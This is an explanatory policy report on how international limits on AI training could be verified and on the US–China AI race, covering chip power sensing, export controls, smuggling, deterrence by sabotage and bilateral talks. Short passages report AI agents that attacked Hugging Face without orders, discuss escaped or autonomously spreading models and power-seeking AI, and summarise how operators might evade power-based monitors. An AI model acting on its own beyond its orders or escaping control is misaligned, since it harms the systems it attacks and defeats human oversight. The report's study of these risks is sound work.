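Electrical measurements might reveal training that the records omit. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A detector trained on a recording of permitted work raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made the recording, the detector could later miss hidden training without any sign that it had failed. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

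A power meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that caught at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Of eight evasion strategies, only varying the amount of work in each training step worked well. It hid training from up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but with a full day of readings the meter still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, this strategy also took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. A real data centre runs many jobs at once, so the method still needs a field test.

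*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute? (2026)* uses a record of power draw to derive an upper bound on how much hidden computation could have taken place, but does not try to identify what kind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* proposes recording the traffic into and out of a cluster, which inspectors could use to check the operator's account.

| Check | What it could show | Status |
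|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
| Sales, building and electricity records | Who owns chips and where they might be | In use, with gaps |
| Inspectors' chip counts | Whether declared chips are present | Possible now, but no AI treaty requires them |
| Power and current readings | Undeclared training | Tested on one chip and in simulation |
| Rerunning recorded work | Whether an operator's records are true | Proposed |
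| Recording network traffic | Evidence of what a cluster did | Proposed |
| Location checks built into chips | Whether a chip has moved | Proposed as a requirement |
| Limits or licences built into chips | Nothing by themselves, but could block prohibited work | Proposed |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, so that beating one layer would not be enough. They acknowledge that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies. Inspectors also need a way to judge the model itself, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore includes certified tests of a model's capabilities among the goals of verification.

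If these methods leave too much doubt, a country could switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would be simple to check but would give up all the benefits of running existing models. Inspectors can't force a government to stop, so an agreement would need penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse which penalties would deter a violation.

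### The trial with China

US export controls differ from a shared limit because they are meant to slow one country while American companies continue. They still provide evidence about how well a government can control where chips go.

In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules in later years, and in April 2025 it banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. It then partly reversed course, deciding in December 2025 to let selected Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 with a 25 percent duty (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). A January 2026 rule limited shipments of each such chip to half the number sold for use in the US and required buyers to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

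Chinese companies could also get compute by renting chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented compute could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this amount equals about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions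 for American companies.

The rule allows some training. On the assumptions above, 750 H100s can do 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, which is more than the strictest proposed ban allows but far less than a frontier run needs. The limit counts linked data centres together, so a company that rented from several unlinked ones might get more computing power, although it would be harder to spread one training run across them.

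The restriction on remote access may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it once doubted that it already had this authority.

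### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. In trade records for 2024–25, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap fits large-scale smuggling, though customs errors could explain some of it.

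The controls have probably still left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. That is about 14 percent of the 20 million that leading designers have produced. Domestic chips have not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025, but that many had defects and the supply was split among many developers.

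The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 showed that Chinese firms could build advanced AI despite the controls. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Both can be right, because a company can make good use of scarce chips and still do better with more. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow in China. If so, their success is weak evidence of what China could do under effective controls.

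No study has isolated the controls' effect on the six-to-twelve-month gap between Chinese and American developers. The gap also reflects differences in money, talent and access to other companies' research, and the controls changed too often for a clean before-and-after comparison.

The costs of the controls are easier to see. The Cairo Review blames them for hundreds of billions of dollars in disruption to the chip industry, Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and lost chances to cooperate on AI safety. The dollar figure is uncertain because it includes effects expected over the next decade. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia lost its whole share of the Chinese market and that Chinese firms put more effort into making their own chips.

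The smuggling figures are discouraging for a shared limit on training. The median estimate of smuggled chips is about 23 times the 29,000 needed in a cluster for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Smuggled chips are spread among many owners, but a government might be able to collect enough of them for one secret run. Export controls can slow a country down even if many chips get through, whereas a single hidden cluster could defeat a ban on dangerous training. But China has had little reason to help the US stop smuggling, and it might act differently under an agreement it had chosen to join.

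### Barnett's closing window

Governments that don't limit AI now might want to later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could make such limits impossible by then. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and bases his analysis on the strict proposal by Scher and colleagues. Under that proposal, governments would move all sizeable chip clusters into monitored data centres, ban training above a compute limit and restrict research that would weaken the limit. People could keep using existing models.

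He identifies 15 ways to lose this option. Some involve hardware, such as smuggling or factories opening in countries that refuse inspection. Others make a compute limit less useful, because developers learn to train on scattered clusters or with fewer operations. Political changes could also remove the option if the economy comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, or a war between the US and China ends any talks.

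Barnett considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new methods that make a training limit less relevant, and the development, release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help people build a more dangerous one.

He counts development as irreversible even if the company never releases the model, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Developers store many versions during training, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. Once a model has been developed, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. This is much harder, since a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a terabyte, so even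 a rule that covered every cluster above 16 H100s would miss a cluster that size.

Barnett recommends that governments:

- track existing chips and require location checks in new ones
- limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent compute from large data centres instead
- keep chip production in few places
- pay for research on monitoring chips
- require companies to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks
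- start exchanging information with rivals, especially between the US and China

Barnett says these measures would impose a relatively small burden today, but that depends on who has to bear it. Small laboratories that could not buy chips would depend on a few cloud companies, and a location check that cannot be turned off gives a government a lot of information about private businesses. Barnett also does not resolve a problem with the advice to keep production concentrated. Export controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for China to build its own supply chain, but give it more reason to try.

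The analysis gives no probabilities or dates. Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This is a good reason to start measures that impose little burden, such as counting chips, but it does not justify every measure regardless of how burdensome it is.

### How fast a compute limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because some researchers measure how well a model predicts text, while others use test scores, which also improve with better data, reinforcement learning or copying from a stronger model. Some improvements also work better in large training runs than in small ones, so estimates based on progress at the frontier may overstate what a small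 secret project could do.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a developer trains for 100 days on H100s at the efficiency assumed earlier. The table shows how the compute needed changes at two of the slower rates.

| Years from now | Compute, threefold yearly fall | H100s | Compute, sixfold yearly fall | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 29,000 | 1 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 9,600 | 1/6 | 4,800 |
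| 2 | 1/9 | 3,200 | 1/36 | 800 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 1,100 | 1/216 | 130 |
| 5 | 1/243 | 120 | 1/7,776 | 4 |

A limit of 10²⁶ operations would cover the model today but not an equally capable one trained three years later, which would need 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations if the requirement fell threefold a year and 4.6 × 10²³ if it fell sixfold. A limit of 10²⁴ would cover the later model only at the threefold rate. The cluster would shrink below 10,000 H100s, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, after about a year at the threefold rate and seven months at the sixfold rate. At a 60-fold rate, this would take three months, and less than one chip would be enough after three years, which suggests that such a rate could not last that long.

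These figures are optimistic in some ways. Newer chips are more powerful, so the clusters would be smaller, and a developer willing to train for a year would need only about a quarter as many chips. But a secret project would need skilled people and knowledge of the latest methods, and it could use only unregistered chips.

Restrictions on research could buy more time. If the number of chips needed in the example falls threefold each year, it reaches 16 H100s after about seven years. If restrictions slowed the fall to 1.5-fold, it would take about 18 years. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, and that officials could interview the fairly small number of leading researchers about their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* explores how countries could check each other's compliance and warns that studying this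 could also help evaders. Such restrictions would block useful discoveries and intrude on scientific freedom, and they would be much less effective once AI could do the research.

A given capability may also become less dangerous over time. If defenders get a strong hacking model first and use it to repair their software, the same ability could do less damage when criminals get it a few years later. That would make a temporary limit more useful. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where defences may take longer to build, and for models that can improve their successors.

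### The lag of open-weight models

A dangerous capability may spread sooner than the table suggests, because people can download a model instead of training one. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, who lag by six to twelve months, so the delay may be somewhat longer. Tests can understate the gap if developers tune their models to do well on them.

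Governments would have little time under either estimate. Anthropic withheld Mythos for about four months. If an open-weight model matched it within a year, governments would have had at most that long to prepare for an unrestricted equivalent.

Governments could lengthen the lag, because open-weight developers need chips too. A compute limit that covered them would stop them from catching up with models trained on more compute than the limit allows, at least until algorithms improved. A government could also forbid companies to publish the parameters of dangerous models. Both measures would have to cover every country with a capable developer. They would also take open-weight models away from the researchers and small companies that rely on being able to inspect and adapt them.

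### The case that inspection will fail

Koonin thinks none of this can constrain frontier development worldwide. He ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest because they need large plants and rare materials. Biological weapons are harder, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a country might vaccinate its own people before an attack. He ranks AI as the hardest because the chips and methods are widely available and have many innocent uses. He argues that someone with "a credit card and a cloud account" could build a capable model from a bedroom.

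He also argues that inspection would affect countries unequally, because open societies would comply visibly while authoritarian governments could treat the rules as optional. A company that disliked strict supervision could move abroad or publish its models.

Someone could run or modify an open-weight model in Koonin's bedroom laboratory, but could not train a frontier model there as training works today. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days in the example above, and a company that rented that many would leave records with the cloud provider. Koonin is right that training looks like weather forecasting to someone outside the building, but someone with instruments inside may be able to tell them apart. Kimpson describes earlier work in which Gargiulo and Kulp used electrical readings to distinguish AI training from other computing with 97 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell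 to between 48 and 88 percent against one form of disguised training, although a second test restored most of the lost accuracy.

*Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It finds the prospects much worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where inspections would face severe political obstacles.

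Koonin's objection is stronger where a government refuses access, because most of the precise methods need equipment inside the data centre. Better sensors cannot settle whether China would allow that, because the question is political. Koonin is also right that inspecting chips does little about a model that people have already copied. Barnett agrees, and his worst case, in which a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model, is close to the world Koonin describes. They disagree mostly about whether that world already exists.

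Koonin and Barnett also draw opposite conclusions from the difficulty. Koonin wants the US to stay at the frontier, require companies to open their safety records to officials, strengthen its defences and seek narrow agreements, such as one on AI designed to make biological weapons. These steps would remain useful if inspection failed. But staying at the frontier means continuing to build the models that Barnett thinks nobody could later control.

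The Oxford report says verification needs a few years of work. If that and the threefold estimate are right, the cluster in the example would be too small for satellites to find reliably by the time the inspection system was ready. A list of chips and their owners would take less time because it needs no new sensors. Each month without one adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

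## National security and the US–China rivalry

Inspections are useful only if the United States and China both want to limit AI development. Many people in Washington would rather the US build the most powerful AI before China can.

### The argument for racing

Companies may soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work. A country that controlled AGI could run large numbers of copies to speed up its research and industry, then turn its economic lead into a military one. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough of a lead to achieve "complete world domination". If China will keep building AGI regardless of what the US does, an American slowdown would only make it more likely that an authoritarian government builds AGI first, and that government might then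 be able to stay in power indefinitely.

People who worry about AI's dangers can accept this argument too. Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so slower development would also slow some of their work. And a country needs a lead before it can give some of it up for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wanted the US to build a healthy lead and then "cash in" parts of it if safety required.

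The idea has had official support for years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that the US was unprepared for Chinese competition and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has said the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

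The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei and Altman, who now favour pacing, have also said that democracies should build AGI first. All four run or invest in technology companies, so they have an interest in the conclusion, and OpenAI has cited competition with China when arguing against copyright rules. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

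### How large and lasting a lead would be

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that AGI could come soon but doubt that the first country to build it would dominate the others. If AI develops through many levels of capability, a country at level 30 could perhaps overpower one at level 15 but might have no such advantage over one at level 29. The winner would then need a long lead, which a rival can prevent by training on the leader's outputs or stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale, where level 5 means protection against the best spies of a major state.

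Turning a better model into military power takes time. Ding and Dafoe studied earlier technologies with many uses and think AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance, because armies still need large numbers of weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

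The best reply is that AI might start improving itself so fast that a short lead becomes a large one. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a lead of six and a half months equals about 7.6 points. If automated research made progress five times as fast and China stayed the same number of months behind, the gap would grow to about 38 points, more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows whether such a speed-up will happen or how long it would last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a speed-up would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

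Some of these doubts also weaken the case for the US slowing down on its own. If China can always steal the best American model, the US cannot get far ahead by racing, and it also cannot rely on its lead to protect it during a pause.

### Whether racing provokes the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case by starting with the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma that they think racers have in mind, then changing it in three steps. They lower the payoff when both countries race because of the dangers, lower the payoff of racing alone because the prize may be smaller than it looks, and raise the payoff of mutual restraint because cooperation brings further benefits.

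| What a country gets if | Racers' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a stag hunt, but the case for restraint depends heavily on the step from the previous column to that one. In the previous column, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races.

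Taken literally, the final payoffs make restraint the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back. If cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint only to 3.5, that probability would have to exceed two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the table cannot show how much trust is needed.

They think no rival is certain to race, so they take no position on what a country should do if its rival were. Racing gives the other side a reason to race too, and a country that holds back can still use deterrence or offer an agreement.

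Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that the US has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do.

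Others read China differently. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said there is "a political and economic imperative in China that revolves around a race", but that in the US the idea of a race serves more to justify policies after the fact. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about a secretive government, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. And the US has become more restrictive since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that one of a racing state's two priorities is trying to slow its competitor, so Chinese officials could reasonably take November's rule on rented chips as a sign that the US is racing.

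### Whether the winner would control what it built

Rendall and colleagues think that international relations scholars have neglected the possibility that AI escapes human control and neither country wins. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These are opinions about systems that nobody has built, but they show that many specialists take the danger seriously.

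Racing leaves less time to reduce that danger. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because developers in a race are less able to stop when a test reveals a problem.

Solving the technical problem would not be enough either. An AI that obeys its owners could help a small group seize power, and a rival might start a war to stop the US from finishing such a system. Companies and governments might also hand decisions to AI one after another until people had little influence left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, and that a faster model does little to speed these up.

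Rendall and colleagues also find weaknesses in Aschenbrenner's plan to get ahead first and slow down later. The plan requires China to refrain from attacking while the US builds superintelligence, and then to accept American terms. It also requires the US government to want to use its lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A national monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the US.

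All this supports a joint slowdown more strongly than a unilateral American one. If China built the same system carelessly a few months later, American caution would have gained only those months. How many months it would gain depends on how well Chinese developers can keep making progress without American models to learn from.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Schmidt proposed another strategy with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI development at Meta. They call it mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. It would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try to build superintelligence. The name recalls mutually assured destruction, the idea that nuclear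 powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

Deterrence would not require rivals to trust each other or let inspectors into their buildings. It could give researchers time to improve safety and diplomats time to negotiate. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study, but they do not know whether it is advisable.

Bombs and computer viruses cannot destroy knowledge. Better algorithms would eventually let a dangerous project do without a large data centre that a rival could attack, just as they would undermine a compute limit. Cyber sabotage might also get harder as companies use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems. That would leave only missiles as a threat, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was inside.

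Deterrence also requires a believable threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with another nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Deterrence could therefore fail to prevent the early stages of a race and then become very dangerous near the end.

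In one of the hacking incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If agents like these broke into a Chinese laboratory while both governments were threatening sabotage, Beijing might not believe it was an accident.

Racing without any deterrence could also lead to war. It would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and might make each side fear that the other could soon find its submarines and missile launchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine which path carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

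### How far behind China is

In a December 2026 analysis of an American slowdown, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following.

The shorter figure comes mainly from Epoch, which found that Chinese models take an average of about seven months to match the scores of American ones, counting from public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so a ChinaTalk writer would add about two months to the lead.

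The longer figure is based on computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. The Institute for Progress calculated from past trends that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese companies recover about six and a half months, or half the lead, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This estimate draws on evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

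Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the gap that Epoch observed. This is encouraging, but the calculation omits ChinaTalk's other adjustments. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain more than six and a half months, because they can also buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later, reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and steal secrets. If the true lead is nine months and fast-following is worth more than six and a half, China would be over 15 months behind without it, compared with the 13 that computing power implies. The estimates are therefore uncertain by at least a few months.

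### Evidence from companies that lost access

American developers have recently made distillation harder, partly by hiding their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI (Zhipu) missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model, partly because of these safeguards.

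Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation mostly affects updates to existing models in the near term, while chip limits affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

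These delays fit ChinaTalk's view that Chinese companies depend heavily on American technology. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and several obstacles arose at about the same time. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation. Chinese companies may also find ways around the new obstacles. Z.AI says a smaller model it released in November performs as well as models several times its size. Distillers can still see what American models do when they write code, even if they cannot see the reasoning, and Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries.

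### If the US limited computing power

ChinaTalk's first scenario restricts the inputs American companies can use to develop AI, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its chips falls back by much less than half.

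A rough calculation shows why. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and each halving costs the same amount of time, one halving costs about three and a quarter months. The result then depends on how much Chinese developers could still gain by following:

| American computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead without fast-following | Lead if following recovers half | Lead if following still recovers 6.5 months |
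|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

If American progress slowed, followers would have less to copy, so the second-to-last column is more plausible than the last. But all these figures are for a single cut. If the US then held its computing power constant while China's kept doubling, China would gain about three more months with each doubling.

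China's supply of computing power is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a third of the computing power that Chinese developers can use to train frontier models. It also estimates that each tenth of this blocked by November's rule would set China's computing power back slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The Commerce Department will decide on licences case by case, so the effect could be small. Chinese chipmakers might also fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

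### If American companies delayed their releases

In the other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. This seems to give China time to catch up, but it also keeps Chinese developers from learning from those models in the meantime.

ChinaTalk concludes that delaying the release of finished American models would probably preserve the true US lead over China and might even widen it. Suppose an American company releases a model as soon as it is finished, and a Chinese developer matches it seven months later. If the company instead holds the model for six months, and the Chinese developer still needs seven months after the release, the developer catches up 13 months after the model was finished. Customers see the same seven-month gap, but the American company is actually further ahead.

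That result holds only if the Chinese developer cannot learn from the model before its release. If it had stolen the model, or had never needed it, it would still catch up after seven months, only one month after American customers got access. The strategy therefore requires better security. American companies would also lose revenue during the delay, although according to ChinaTalk, their Chinese competitors would not necessarily gain it.

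The option that least threatens the American lead also does the least to limit recursive self-improvement, since companies could keep using their unreleased models to build the next ones.

Some safety measures cost much less than either scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a large developer might spend $25 million testing a model for dangerous abilities, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. But it also reports that people at AI companies expect the main burden to be complexity and staff. Estimates like this are little help in judging the effects of a long pause, but they weaken the claim that any safety rule would give China the lead.

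Both scenarios would look worse for the US if progress became much faster once AI did most of the research. A month's delay would then mean a larger gap in capability, and a company that barred its AI from research could fall behind one that did not. Chinese developers might also find better methods, although according to ChinaTalk there is little reason to expect companies with fewer chips to innovate faster.

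### Why no lead may seem large enough

Even a reliable estimate might not persuade Washington to slow down. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, thinks the rivalry is mostly a matter of fear. Politicians who hear that Chinese models are behind can always point to something else China does well. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but this does not make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Some well-known researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still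 did in 2025.

A single impressive model can also change perceptions quickly. On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said the release of Kimi K3 had made everyone in the American AI community "a little bit afraid", even though the US had been pulling further ahead in the months before.

Some of this anxiety is reasonable, because benchmarks can miss important abilities and officials have to plan for unpleasant surprises. But Qian's question points to a weakness in the plan to race now and slow down later. Unless the US states how large a lead it needs before slowing down, it can always postpone the slowdown. Automating AI research to extend the lead would also bring on the danger that slowing down is supposed to reduce.

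### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China first held high-level talks on AI's dangers near San Francisco in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, in Peru in November 2024, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

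Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, and Berkowitz (2026) then reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the countries would hold a regular dialogue and that the White House expected a meeting by November.

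*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they do not promise to limit development. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The two sides can hold talks while using different terms, but a treaty would need to define exactly what it restricted.

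In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US–China AI dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. A direct channel for alerting each other to superintelligence incidents was still a proposal on 12 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on it.

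To set up the US–China AI incident channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and both would then have to agree on which ones to pass on, Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). A likely case is an agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Chan expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents, so for now the White House might learn about one from the news, as it could have with the Hugging Face incident.

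The channel could make an accident less likely to start a conflict, though it would not slow AI development. It may also be useful practice, since governments that cannot tell each other about an escaped agent are unlikely to let inspectors into their data centres.

### Chinese views of a slowdown

Public Chinese reactions to pacing, such as those from the *Global Times* and Fudan University, have expressed suspicion of American motives. Amodei has given some grounds for this by saying he wants the US to keep China as far behind as possible while slowing its own development. Chinese leaders may see pacing much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American advantage.

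American actions in November probably did not help. Less than a week after news of Bessent's speech, the US issued the rule against rented chips, which ChinaTalk says his department helped write. For the US, the two policies are compatible, since one reduces the risk of accidents and the other protects the US lead. But Chinese officials had already complained in Switzerland about export controls, and the new rule gives them another reason to doubt that the US wants a shared limit.

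Chinese officials could distrust an American plan to limit AI without opposing all limits. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued in 2025 that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, even without their government's agreement, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. The slowdown in China would be more likely to last if Chinese leaders also believed AI was dangerous.

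### Agreements within reach

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest result may be close to the most that current relations allow. According to VOA, he explains that the US is ahead and does not want to give up its advantage, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up and does not want to freeze its position in second place. In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs a Washington research centre on AI, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. The dialogue four months later shows that such attitudes can change quickly, although talking does not commit either side to much.

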